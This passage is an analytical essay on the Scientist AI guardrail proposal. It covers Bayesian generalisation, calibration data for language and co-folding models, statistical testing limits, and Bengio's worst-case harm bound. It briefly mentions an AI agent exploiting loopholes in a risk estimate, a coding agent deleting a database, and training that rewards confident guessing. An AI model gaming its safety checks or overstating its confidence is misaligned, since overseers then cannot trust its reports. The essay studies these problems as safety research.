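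A critic replied that a Bayesian learner has no guarantee on unfamiliar inputs either, because its predictions there depend on the prior. If the prior is a distribution over neural networks, the critic argued, many networks in the posterior will have learned to go right, as many in an ensemble would. The critic also asked why researchers who have a better prior shouldn't train an ordinary network in a way that favours the same solutions.

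The defender agreed that a Bayesian learner with a neural-network prior should behave much like a very large ensemble, but thought it might need less compute than a large enough ensemble, make theorems easier to prove, handle very improbable events better, or have a prior that people could inspect. The critic thought only the last of these advantages was valuable and saw no need for Bayesian methods to achieve it. The defender conceded that any practical benefit was speculative until someone had a concrete algorithm.

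The experiments above cast doubt on the point they agreed on. On shifted images, a near-exact posterior over networks behaved very differently from an ensemble, and usually worse. An ensemble also weights each pattern by how often training finds it, while a posterior weights it by its prior probability and its fit to the data. If training finds "go right" 99% of the time, all five networks in an ensemble will learn it in about 95% of cases, and an ensemble of a thousand will give the alternative only about 1% of the weight. A posterior whose prior treats the two rules as equally plausible would give each 50%.

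The critic was right that this advantage comes from the prior. It is hard to obtain, because someone has to express the better prior in a form that training can use. Scientist AI attempts this with a prior over causal theories. For Scientist AI, the critic's question is whether such a prior gives sensible answers in new conditions, and whether the network can reproduce them there.

### What carries over from old data

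Bengio and colleagues argue that, for the network, the usual problem of generalising from training to deployment becomes a problem of optimisation, because P_n is defined even for queries about conditions that nobody has observed. Developers could therefore train Q on questions about a reaction at 250 °C without knowing what really happens at that temperature. This is an advantage over an image classifier, which needs labelled examples. But it helps only if training covers the right questions, and the paper still has to assume that Q converges to P_n on the questions people ask.

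For the posterior, Bengio and colleagues rely on their requirement that future events share causal mechanisms with past ones. The function that determines a new outcome from its causes must be identical to one that determined a past outcome. Whatever the system has learned about a mechanism then applies wherever that mechanism operates.

Data from distant cases can be relevant when the cases share a mechanism. In the example of the untested reaction, P_n had no evidence about 250 °C because its only data came from cooler trials of the same reaction. A system with data from all of chemistry might have records of other reactions with the same side reaction at high temperatures. If those records favoured the explosive theory by 10,000 to 1, they would outweigh the 10-bit penalty, and the probability of an explosion would rise from 0.1% to about 91%.

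However, a mechanism can be the same everywhere and still be unknown where nobody has tested it. The rule y = x² applies at both x = 0.5 and x = 10, but points between 0 and 0.3 barely distinguish it from a straight line. Both theories of the reaction also satisfy the requirement, since even the explosive theory has one unchanging law, which includes a side reaction that starts at 200 °C. The requirement excludes laws that change over time but still allows an unchanging law with effects that nobody has seen.

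The reply is strongest when a new case combines parts that researchers have already tested separately. Suppose a molecule's energy is roughly the sum of contributions from its chemical groups, and chemists know the contributions of 50 groups. They can estimate the energy of any of the 19,600 molecules that combine three different groups, even if they have made only a few hundred. The estimate fails if two groups react violently with each other and no tested molecule contained both.

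A proponent could answer that even this reaction follows from quantum mechanics, which experiments have tested very thoroughly. An ideal posterior has unlimited computing power, so it could work out the danger from the basic laws without seeing the two groups together. This is a strong argument about P_n for much of chemistry. The difficulty is then with Q, which would have to approximate a calculation that may be far too long to carry out. The argument is also less helpful in fields such as ecology, where the basic laws are known but the outcome depends on many details nobody has measured.

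The proponents' second argument is about language. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to understand sentences it has never seen as people do, by knowing the words and how sentences are put together. They argue that a statement's meaning has to stay consistent with its paraphrases, translations and logical consequences, and with related measurements. If a question is still ambiguous, the system should spread its probability over the possible readings instead of confidently choosing one.

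If this works, the system will be able to interpret the question "Does this compound explode at 250 °C?" even when the compound is new. But that won't determine the answer, because the question means the same thing under both theories of the reaction.

The third argument is that explicit reasoning can work further from the training data than intuition can. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network's immediate answers may be incoherent and "brittle out of distribution", and they rely on the Explainer to compensate. This should work well if every step is familiar and only the combination is new. A question about a new compound might depend on whether the compound forms a certain intermediate, whether that intermediate releases gas, and whether the vessel can withstand the pressure. If the data cover each of these steps, the system can reach a well-founded answer about a compound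 that nobody has made. But if the intermediate is unlike any in the data, the probability that it releases gas comes from the prior or from the network's extrapolation, and the final answer can be no more reliable than that probability.

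## How well calibrated are current AI systems on new questions?

Current AI systems are often overconfident on questions unlike those in their training data. In early 2026, leading language models answered more than half the questions on a very hard academic exam incorrectly, with calibration errors of about 50 percentage points. Models that predict how drugs bind to proteins fail much more often on unfamiliar cases, and their confidence scores only modestly predict these failures.

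None of these systems is a Scientist AI. Developers train language models to imitate text, then reward them for answers that people approve of or that pass automatic tests. A Scientist AI would have no such rewards, so the overconfidence of language models doesn't show that it would be overconfident too. The protein models are a closer comparison in one respect, because nobody trains them to please a reader, but they don't weigh rival causal theories. Their results can show whether a neural network's confidence stays calibrated on new cases. That is evidence about the trained predictor Q, but not about the ideal posterior P_n.

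### Measuring a language model's confidence

A language model writes text one fragment at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probability the model assigns to each answer letter. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates this percentage as text, so it can differ from the probability assigned to the answer letter.

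Either way, researchers can calculate a calibration error, as Ovadia and colleagues did for distorted images. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and the other half with 60%, and half the answers in each group are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 40 and 10 percentage points. Their average, 25 points, is the expected calibration error. The root-mean-square (RMS) error squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root, which gives more weight to large gaps. In this example, the RMS error is 29 points.

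### What pretraining provides

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge body of writing. Its predictions are scored by log-loss, which encourages calibration. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were well calibrated on many kinds of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, provided the questions were in the right format.

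They also trained models to estimate, before proposing any answer, the probability that they knew it. The models did this well, and the skill partly carried over to new tasks, but their probabilities on those tasks were poorly calibrated. The models are now old, but the experiment is still relevant to Scientist AI because it trained them to estimate their own knowledge accurately.

Pretraining also encourages models to be calibrated only about what people write, not about what is true. LawZero's contextualization step is meant to solve this problem.

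*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a calibrated text generator will sometimes write false statements, even under ideal conditions. Suppose a model has to complete a sentence about an obscure compound's melting point, and five values are equally plausible. It can be calibrated by giving each value 20%, but the value it writes will be false four times out of five. According to the paper, later training reduces such errors but makes the model less calibrated. A Scientist AI would face less conflict between staying calibrated and avoiding false statements, because users would ask for the probability of a particular value and it could answer 20%.

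### What later training rewards

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students facing a hard exam. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. If tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, a guess with probability p of being right would earn p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%.

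Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that training and testing both reward guessing. They want developers of existing benchmarks to change the scoring, because adding separate tests for false statements would leave the main incentive to guess in place. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely used benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. It also argues, more from reasoning than from measurement, that training on human ratings rewards confident answers whether or not they are right.

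The exam analogy explains why models guess, but not fully why they report high confidence in their guesses. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model could give its best guess, say it was 10% confident, and lose nothing. That grading doesn't penalise a false "95%" either, but log-loss on the stated confidence would.

A milder change is to reward a model for declining to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers. Moderate rewards considerably reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This is good evidence that incentives cause some of the guessing. But this training only teaches a model when to decline. It doesn't make answers given with 90% confidence correct 90% of the time, and it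 requires training questions whose answers a program can check.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The most widely reported calibration figures for hard questions come from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 questions written by experts around the world. The questions cover mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences, and each has a known answer that nobody can quickly find online. Scale Labs, which publishes a leaderboard for the exam, calculates each model's RMS calibration error from its stated confidence.

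The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale AI's results as of 18 February 2026. The last column below shows the confidence level that would produce the reported error if a model gave the same confidence to every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Equivalent constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
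| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 89% |

Some of this error comes from faults in the exam. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers, then rescored Gemini 3 Pro. The model's calibration error fell from 56 to 49 on the full exam, and from 74 to 45 on the questions that needed revision. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found wrong or physically impossible reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions. These faults make models look more overconfident than they are, but most of Gemini's error remained after the corrections.

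The choice of questions also affects the results, because the organisers screened out those that leading models could already answer. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to each of 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. It is perfectly calibrated on those questions, but an exam made up of the 200 it got wrong would show 80% confidence and no correct answers. Newer models were not used in the original screening, but they may share many of the older models' mistakes. The exam therefore shows that stated confidence is unreliable on questions that models find hard, but it doesn't measure calibration on expert questions in general.

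Newer models get more answers right. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis listed scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* of 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5. Higher accuracy alone reduces an overconfident model's calibration error, even if the model gets no better at recognising its mistakes. A model that always stated 95% confidence would have a calibration error of about 40 points at Fable 5's accuracy, and a larger one at lower accuracy.

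### Forecasting scientific results

Asking a model about discoveries published after its training data ended imitates novel science better than asking it exam questions, because experts already know the answers to exam questions. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models this way, using 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026.

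For one kind of question, six models had to choose which of four mechanisms would make an advance possible. On events after their training cutoffs, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 70%. Their expected calibration errors were only about 3 and 2 percentage points, so models with ordinary training can be well calibrated on some new questions. The other four models had calibration errors of at least 20 points. Average accuracy across the models was lower in chemistry (48%) than in biology (64%).

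All six models did badly at predicting whether a particular result would appear by a given date. GPT-5.4 was right 49% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 53%, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. The models' calibration errors ranged from 16 to 31 points, which, with accuracy near 50%, corresponds to an average confidence of very roughly 65% to 80%. For a guardrail, such errors are less serious than wrong answers given with 99% confidence, because Bengio's three-way classifier would treat 70% as "unknown". But these averages could still include some confident errors.

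These yes-or-no results are hard to interpret because of how the questions were chosen. One question asked whether researchers would find that certain drugs strengthen the painkilling effect of morphine and fentanyl in mice without increasing the opioids' effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered "no", partly on the grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by the deadline. This reasoning was sensible, since most specific findings that someone could describe in advance never appear. But Wu and colleagues wrote the questions from published findings and altered versions of them, so about 43% of the answers were "yes". A forecaster well calibrated about all possible findings would look badly miscalibrated on these questions.

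Novelty also explains little of the poor yes-or-no score, because GPT-5.4 did only about one percentage point worse on events after its training cutoff than on earlier ones. Wu and colleagues found that people could answer such questions. On 100 events in AI research, participants were right 73% of the time, while GPT-4o, a much older model, was right 52.5% of the time with the same background material. The researchers told participants to skip events they recognised, but some familiarity may have remained.

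### Predicting how molecules fit together

Many drugs work by attaching to a pocket in a protein. Co-folding models predict the three-dimensional structure of a protein with a small molecule, called a ligand, bound to it. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tests four of these models on Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 structures released after the models' training data ended. A prediction counts as correct if the ligand is within 2 ångströms (0.2 billionths of a metre) of its measured position and has nearly the right contacts with the protein.

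For each structure, Škrinjar and colleagues found the most similar one in the training data, comparing both the pocket and the ligand's position in it. Accuracy fell steadily as similarity decreased. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports that, for 90 ligands in the least similar group, AlphaFold3 was right about 29% of the time, ESMFold2 28% and Protenix 21%.

The unfamiliar structures weren't intrinsically harder. Škrinjar and colleagues also tested docking programs, which use physical rules to fit a ligand into a given protein. Given the protein's true shape, these programs did about equally well at every level of similarity to the AI models' training data. A newer model, Boltz-2, had more than 25,000 additional database entries to learn from, so more of the test cases resembled its training data. It did no better than its predecessor on those that were still unfamiliar.

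Each model also produces a score called ipTM, which estimates how accurately it has predicted the contact between the ligand and the protein. The score is not a probability of being right, and its meaning differs between models. The best cut-off for separating right from wrong predictions was 0.99 for Protenix but 0.75 for Chai-1.

Škrinjar and colleagues tested these cut-offs on equal numbers of right and wrong predictions at each level of similarity. The cut-offs classified 70% to 90% of predictions correctly for Boltz-1 and less than 75% for the other models, with no clear decline on unfamiliar structures. But a high score can still be less trustworthy on unfamiliar structures, because fewer of the predictions there are right. Suppose a cut-off accepts 75% of right predictions and rejects 75% of wrong ones. If 70% of all predictions are right, as they might be for familiar structures,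 then 87.5% of those above the cut-off are right. If only 25% are right, as for many unfamiliar structures, then only 50% of those above the cut-off are right. A chemist who learned to trust high scores on familiar proteins would therefore be badly overconfident on new ones.

*Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) found that disagreement between predictions is a better warning sign. Co-folding models start from random noise, so they can produce a different structure on each run. Broster and colleagues took 25 predictions from each of seven models for every case and measured how closely the predictions agreed. The table compares this agreement with ipTM and with the ligand's chemical similarity to the training data.

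| Measure | Share right in the highest-scoring tenth | Share right in the lowest-scoring tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between predictions | 96.1% | 5.8% |
| ipTM | 92.1% | 27.3% |
| Ligand similarity | 80.8% | 24.9% |

A right prediction had a higher ipTM than a wrong one about 76% of the time, and higher agreement about 87% of the time. The prediction with the highest ipTM in each set of 25 was right 60.4% of the time, hardly better than the 58.6% for a random choice. *Pyrite* (2026), by the developers of a competing model, likewise reports that choosing predictions by three public models' own confidence barely beats choosing at random.

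Agreement between samples remained useful on unfamiliar structures. In 205 sets with high agreement but low similarity to the training data, 82% of the top predictions were right. This is encouraging for Scientist AI, which would also draw many samples and average them. But 18% were wrong despite high agreement, and all 25 samples come from the same network with the same weights, so they can share the same mistake.

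**Altered binding sites.** Masters, Mahmoud and Lill deliberately produced such shared mistakes in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (2025). They changed the 11 amino acids in a protein that touch ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. In one test they replaced all 11 with phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the pocket where ATP binds. In a physical simulation, the probability that ATP stays bound was 61% for the original protein and zero for the altered one. Two of the four co-folding models still placed ATP entirely in the blocked pocket, and the other two remained biased towards it.

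They then made similar changes to the 285 protein–ligand pairs in a standard collection and ran AlphaFold3 on them. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, 78% placed the ligand in its measured position before any changes, and between 42% and 52% still did afterward, depending on the type of change. High confidence therefore did little to rule out this error. Masters and colleagues suggest that the models rely heavily on related proteins found in databases. The altered protein still resembles the same relatives, so much of the network's input stays the same.

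When Masters and colleagues replaced the 11 amino acids with glycine, the smallest one, ATP still had a 42% chance of staying bound in the simulation. This change was less decisive than the others because a model that left ATP in place was not clearly wrong. The models also have to put the ligand somewhere, so only a low confidence score can indicate that it may not bind at all.

Another test of unfamiliar ligands gave better results. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that AlphaFold3 placed 449 of 489 ligands (92%) in the right part of an enzyme called Mac1, compared with 80% for a docking program. Many of the ligands differed from those in the training data, but all of them bind to the same enzyme, so the result doesn't show how well AlphaFold3 handles new binding pockets. *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* examined a related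 task, scoring how well molecules fit proteins, and found that common benchmarks don't reflect the difficulty of new proteins.

### The error bars of human scientists

Human scientists are also overconfident, even about careful measurements. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared historical values of physical constants with later, more accurate ones and found that the reported uncertainties were consistently too small. They note that physicists have to judge how large an undetected systematic error might be, such as one caused by a faulty instrument that shifts every reading the same way.

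According to the blog Overcoming Bias, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside their 98% intervals, when only 2% should have. In seven other sets of estimates, the share outside ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true errors were about 1.3 times as large as reported where 7% fell outside, 1.6 times where 14% did, and four times where 57% did.

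Physicists' errors are much smaller than the 50-point errors on Humanity's Last Exam, but the tasks are too different to compare fairly, since the physicists had measured the quantities in question. Weather forecasters, who have years of practice in giving probabilities, are quite well calibrated. They also find out within a day or so whether they were right, while a physicist may wait decades.

A Scientist AI could learn from this record if it treated published error bars as claims by their authors. It could then compare old claims with later measurements, conclude that 98% intervals miss the true value more than 2% of the time, and perhaps widen them. This would work best in fields with many repeated measurements. But LawZero's design enters direct measurements as facts, and a hidden instrument fault could affect all the readings on a new subject. The system could learn from past error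 rates that such faults occur, but not which readings have one.

### What different training would change

Scientist AI's training would remove the reward for lucky guesses and the pressure to sound convincing. It would also let the system give a probability where a language model has to give a single answer. These changes could correct a substantial part of language models' overconfidence, especially on questions where the network already contains information suggesting that its answer may be wrong. The tests that rewarded "I don't know" support this.

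A training objective that rewards honest confidence estimates can penalise only the errors that occur during training, so it would not necessarily correct those that appear when a network moves away from its training data. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate their own knowledge, but the estimates were poorly calibrated on new tasks. Co-folding models learn their confidence scores by comparing predictions with measured structures, without human raters who might reward unwarranted confidence. Yet AlphaFold3 often remained highly confident in a predicted position that the altered protein no longer supported.

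A proponent could answer that neither kind of system reasons from explicit theories. The docking results support this, because physical rules worked on unfamiliar structures when the programs had the protein's true shape. A Scientist AI that knew those rules might do much better than a co-folding model. But when Škrinjar and colleagues used protein shapes predicted by AlphaFold3, docking accuracy again depended on similarity to the training data. A Scientist AI would therefore also need to predict the protein's shape reliably, or be uncertain enough about the shape to keep its final probability away from 0 and 1.

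LawZero's planned comparison of small models could help separate the two causes if it included questions about results published after the training data ended. Both models would learn from the same source material, so a large difference in calibration would suggest that the training method was the cause. If both were equally overconfident about new compounds, the cause would more likely be the network's extrapolation or the data.

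## Can caution and testing catch confident errors in novel science?

Caution and testing can catch many confident errors, but not a danger that is absent from both the data and every theory the system considers. Ruling out even moderately rare errors takes tens of thousands of independent test cases, and the results may not apply to a design found by searching for the best one. A guardrail that acts on the most alarming plausible theory protects better, but it may block almost everything new. For many experiments, the most useful precaution is to run a smaller version that people can stop and reverse.

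### An experiment that nobody has run

A laboratory wants to run a new process at full scale, under conditions never created before. The process should yield a valuable material, but an unknown mechanism could make it spread outside the laboratory and cause irreversible damage. A guardrail blocks any action with a predicted probability of serious harm above 1 in 10,000. The standard theory of the process predicts no harm. A rival theory, in which the process can run away, predicts harm with a probability of 50%, but its posterior probability is only 1 in 100,000. Averaging the two predictions, weighted by the posterior probability of each theory, gives a 1 in 200,000 chance of harm, so the guardrail allows the run.

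Unlike a weather service, the laboratory has no record of similar cases to learn from, and some kinds of damage would take years to appear. If the predictor wrongly reports danger, the laboratory loses time and perhaps the material, but it can investigate further and change its mind. Acting even once on a wrong report of safety may have consequences the laboratory can never undo.

A low risk limit for each run doesn't keep the total risk low when there are many runs. If laboratories carried out 1,000 runs, each with a true risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 10%.

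The figure of 1 in 200,000 also assumes that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the possibility of a flaw:

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the laboratory thinks there is a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of harm if there is one. The risk of harm from a flaw is then 1 in 10,000, which is 20 times the predictor's figure and enough by itself to reach the guardrail's limit. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a physicist's remark that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10^−40, a figure far smaller than the chance of an error in the argument.

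Serious flaws occur in high-stakes work. Ord and colleagues describe the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out lithium-7's contribution. They also describe a particle collider that ran for five years before anyone noticed a gap in its safety argument. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. A corrected analysis still found the risk very low.

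A Bayesian posterior allows for error in any one theory on the list because it averages over all of them. But the figure of 1 in 200,000 does not allow for a theory missing from the list or a mistake in the calculation.

Independent arguments for safety would help. If two independent arguments each had a 1% chance of being flawed, both would be flawed in only 1 in 10,000 cases. But two answers from the same network, or from two networks with the same training data, are unlikely to be independent.

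### How many successful tests are enough?

Developers could test the predictor on questions that it answers with "safe" and that experiments later settle. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a programming textbook, gives the standard calculation. If the error rate is p, the chance of n independent cases without an error is (1 − p)^n. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when p is 1 in 10,000:

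n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

At 100 settled questions a year, collecting that many would take 300 years. A single error in the test raises the number further.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases with no errors | Cases with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

A good predictor can also fail such a test. If its true error rate were 1 in 20,000, half the allowed rate, it would still have a 78% chance of making at least one error in 30,000 cases.

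The calculation assumes that runs are independent and, as a simplification that *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) explains, that every run is equally likely to fail. Scientific questions rarely satisfy either condition. Suppose the 30,000 cases come from 300 families of materials, and the predictor is either right about a whole family or wrong about all of it. The test then has only 300 independent cases and supports an error rate below 1%, rather than below 0.01%. The cases must also resemble the questions people will ask in use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) notes that all empirical testing of AI systems relies on this assumption.

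Simulations could supply more cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends them because collecting enough labelled test data usually takes a long time. But a simulator built on the standard theory would show the laboratory's process to be safe in every run, so even millions of them would not test the rival theory.

Other methods get more information from the same number of tests. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that an AI system's next output will contain a new kind of failure. The classic Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If 1,000 tests reveal five kinds of failure that each occur once, the estimate is 0.5%. Li and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit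 on the chance. A developer can check this limit after every test and stop testing when it is low enough. On records of real coding sessions, their limits were tighter than those from a version of the Good–Turing method corrected for repeated checking.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. They measured how likely each tested query was to produce an unwanted behaviour and extrapolated from the highest probabilities. Such methods are useful because, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out, direct testing can't precisely measure how often very rare behaviours occur.

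Both approaches require someone to recognise a failure when it occurs. A developer can see that a coding agent has deleted a database, but nobody can distinguish a false "safe" verdict about an unknown mechanism from a true one until someone runs the experiment.

### When a search finds the predictor's mistakes

Even a very large, representative test would not cover the laboratory's next step, searching for the best version of its process. Suppose an AI agent generates 100,000 designs. Only 50 would perform well enough to be worth building, and 40 of these are dangerous, because the strong reaction that makes them perform well can also run out of control. The predictor flags 30 of the dangerous designs, misses the other 10, and is right about all the rest, so its error rate is 1 in 10,000.

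The agent discards the 30 flagged designs and keeps the 20 that perform well and look safe. Ten of these 20 are dangerous, so if the laboratory picks one at random, it has a 50% chance of picking a dangerous one, although the predictor's average error rate is only 0.01%.

A guarantee that holds on average over queries fails here because the search changes the query distribution. Each of the 20 designs makes up 1 in 100,000 of the original list but 1 in 20 of the final one, so it is 5,000 times as likely to come up. The error rate can grow by up to the same factor, from 0.01% to as much as 50%. Epistemic caution has the same weakness because its guarantee also applies to queries as a whole.

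Selecting designs that look safe favours those whose risk is underestimated, even when danger is unrelated to performance. Suppose 1,000 designs each have a true risk of 1%, and the predictor's estimates are typically too high or too low by a factor of ten. The lowest estimate will be around 1 in 170,000. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, describe the same bias in choosing an AI agent's actions. Picking the most ambitious option that still looks safe favours options with an underestimated risk.

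A search can find errors in the trained predictor Q that the ideal posterior P_n does not have. It can also find questions on which a poor prior makes P_n too optimistic. But if the prior is right and the calculation exact, a search that uses only the data and the posterior's own answers can't create a bias, because each answer already takes all the data into account. Designs with a 1% posterior risk would then cause harm 1% of the time on average, however the agent chose them.

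### Acting on the most worrying plausible theory

Averaging over theories can hide a danger that only an improbable theory predicts. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority could outvote the right member, so any member who predicts too much harm from an action can block it. The paper limits the committee to theories that are plausible enough given the data.

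The simplest result applies when all observations come independently from the same source. For each theory, the guardrail multiplies the theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts. It then uses the harm estimate from the theory with the largest product. In the laboratory's case, the product is zero for the standard theory and 0.000005 for the rival, so the guardrail uses the rival's 50% harm estimate and blocks the run.

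With enough data, the chosen theory's harm estimate is at least as high as the true theory's. This is because the true theory eventually has the highest posterior probability, so another theory can have a larger product of probability and predicted harm only if it predicts more harm.

Nobody can tell when there is enough data, because the theorem gives no rate of convergence. It also requires every pair of theories to predict different observations. If all the data come from small runs for which the standard and rival theories make the same predictions, the true theory may never become the more probable one.

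**Dependent data.** Scientists choose experiments in light of earlier results, so their data are not independent. Bengio and colleagues have a second result that covers this case and also allows different theories to make the same predictions. If the true theory generates the data, there is at least a 99% chance that its posterior probability never falls below 1% of its prior. This follows because 1 divided by that posterior probability is never expected to rise. By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity with that property has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value.

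The guardrail can rank the theories by posterior probability and shortlist each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is below 1% of the true theory's prior probability, there is at least a 99% chance that the true theory always stays on the shortlist. As long as it does, the highest harm estimate on the shortlist is at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

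This guarantee holds even after a search through 100,000 designs, because it covers every question at once. But it requires the guardrail to use exact posteriors and find the most worrying theory on the shortlist, and a neural network would only approximate both steps. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of the network's errors as an open problem, including the possibility that an agent learns to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate.

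### The cost of considering everything

Suppose the true theory takes 100 bits to describe and has a prior of 2^−100, or about 8 × 10^−31. If we allow a 1% chance of failure, the cut-off must be below 1% of that prior, or about 8 × 10^−33. The laboratory's rival theory has a probability of 1 in 100,000, which is more than 10^27 times that cut-off. A realistic theory would probably take far more than 100 bits to describe, so the cut-off would have to be even lower.

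For every new experiment, and even for the decision to do nothing, some theory above such a cut-off predicts disaster. For example, a theory might match the standard one except for predicting that this particular run ends in catastrophe. If that exception takes 60 bits to describe, the theory's probability given the data so far is about 10^−18, far above 8 × 10^−33.

The laboratory could raise the cut-off to 1 in a million, which would remove the theory with the arbitrary exception and keep the rival theory. But the 99% guarantee would then apply only if the true theory's prior was above 1 in 10,000, which means a description of at most about 13 bits.

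Critics of an early version of the proposal predicted that it would paralyse an AI, because a theory such as "harm follows whenever people wouldn't understand what is happening" is not especially improbable. One reply was that a paralysed AI is harmless, and that a cautious first generation could still do useful work. But developers would be tempted to make a paralysed AI less cautious until it became useful, and would lose the guarantee.

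An experiment in the 2024 paper illustrates this trade-off. An agent repeatedly chose among 10 actions, each with a random set of features. A hidden rule determined which features raised the payoff, and all 1,024 possible rules were equally likely at the start. If the payoff exceeded a threshold, the agent "died" and the episode ended, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

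With a low cut-off, the worst-case guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a cut-off near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. Intermediate cut-offs performed about as well as a guardrail that used the ordinary posterior average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. The ordinary average also prevented all deaths when the limit on harm was low enough. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the worst-case rule is better than an ordinary average with a stricter limit.

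With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 99% guarantee requires a cut-off below about 0.00001. In practice, the harm estimates were high enough more often than guaranteed, but at high cut-offs this average was misleading because less dangerous actions raised it. The guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions with a true 50% chance of death.

### If every theory on the list is false

In that experiment, the true rule was always on the list. When no theory on the list is true, Bengio and colleagues say that the convergence result for independent data still holds for the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence. If there is only one such pseudo-true theory, the guardrail's estimate will eventually be at least as high as the harm that theory predicts. This guarantee doesn't limit the real harm, because a pseudo-true theory, like theory C earlier, can be confidently wrong about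 anything new.

The proof for dependent data offers even less help when the true theory is missing, because it tracks that theory's posterior probability. In his February 2024 essay, Bengio considered missing theories the serious danger. Including a false theory that predicts harm usually only makes the system too cautious.

The worst-case rule can still work when every theory on the list is false in some respect, as long as one of them is right about the harm. The laboratory's rival theory could be wrong about how fast the process spreads, or why, and the rule could still use it to block a dangerous run. People often reason this way, imagining what could go wrong even though they lack a complete theory of the world. Bengio and colleagues suggest basing bounds on such partial explanations, which might remove the need for a single model that is right about everything, but they list this as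 an open problem.

### Abstention, unfamiliar inputs and sets of priors

The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues also lets the predictor decline to answer by returning "no prediction", which can trigger a safe fallback. But the system would not abstain in the laboratory's case, because a probability of 1 in 200,000 looks like near certainty. Checking whether repeated samples agree would help, but in the protein tests by Broster and colleagues this check still missed some errors on unfamiliar structures.

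The system could instead abstain whenever a question looks unfamiliar. One measure of unfamiliarity is the ratio of how often a design comes up in the new search to how often it came up in past practice, which was 5,000 for the designs in the earlier example. According to Prinster and colleagues, Damani and colleagues proposed a ratio of this kind as a safety filter in 2023 but left the user to choose the threshold. Such a filter catches danger only when the input is unusual, so it misses a new mechanism in a design that looks ordinary. In novel science it also flags too much, because every new experiment is unfamiliar, so it doesn't help to find the dangerous ones.

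A third option, from the theory of imprecise probability, is to use a set of priors instead of one and report the resulting range of answers. Suppose reasonable people could give the laboratory's rival theory a prior anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 million, and the data don't distinguish it from the standard theory. The probability of harm then ranges from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200 million. A guardrail that used the upper end would block the run.

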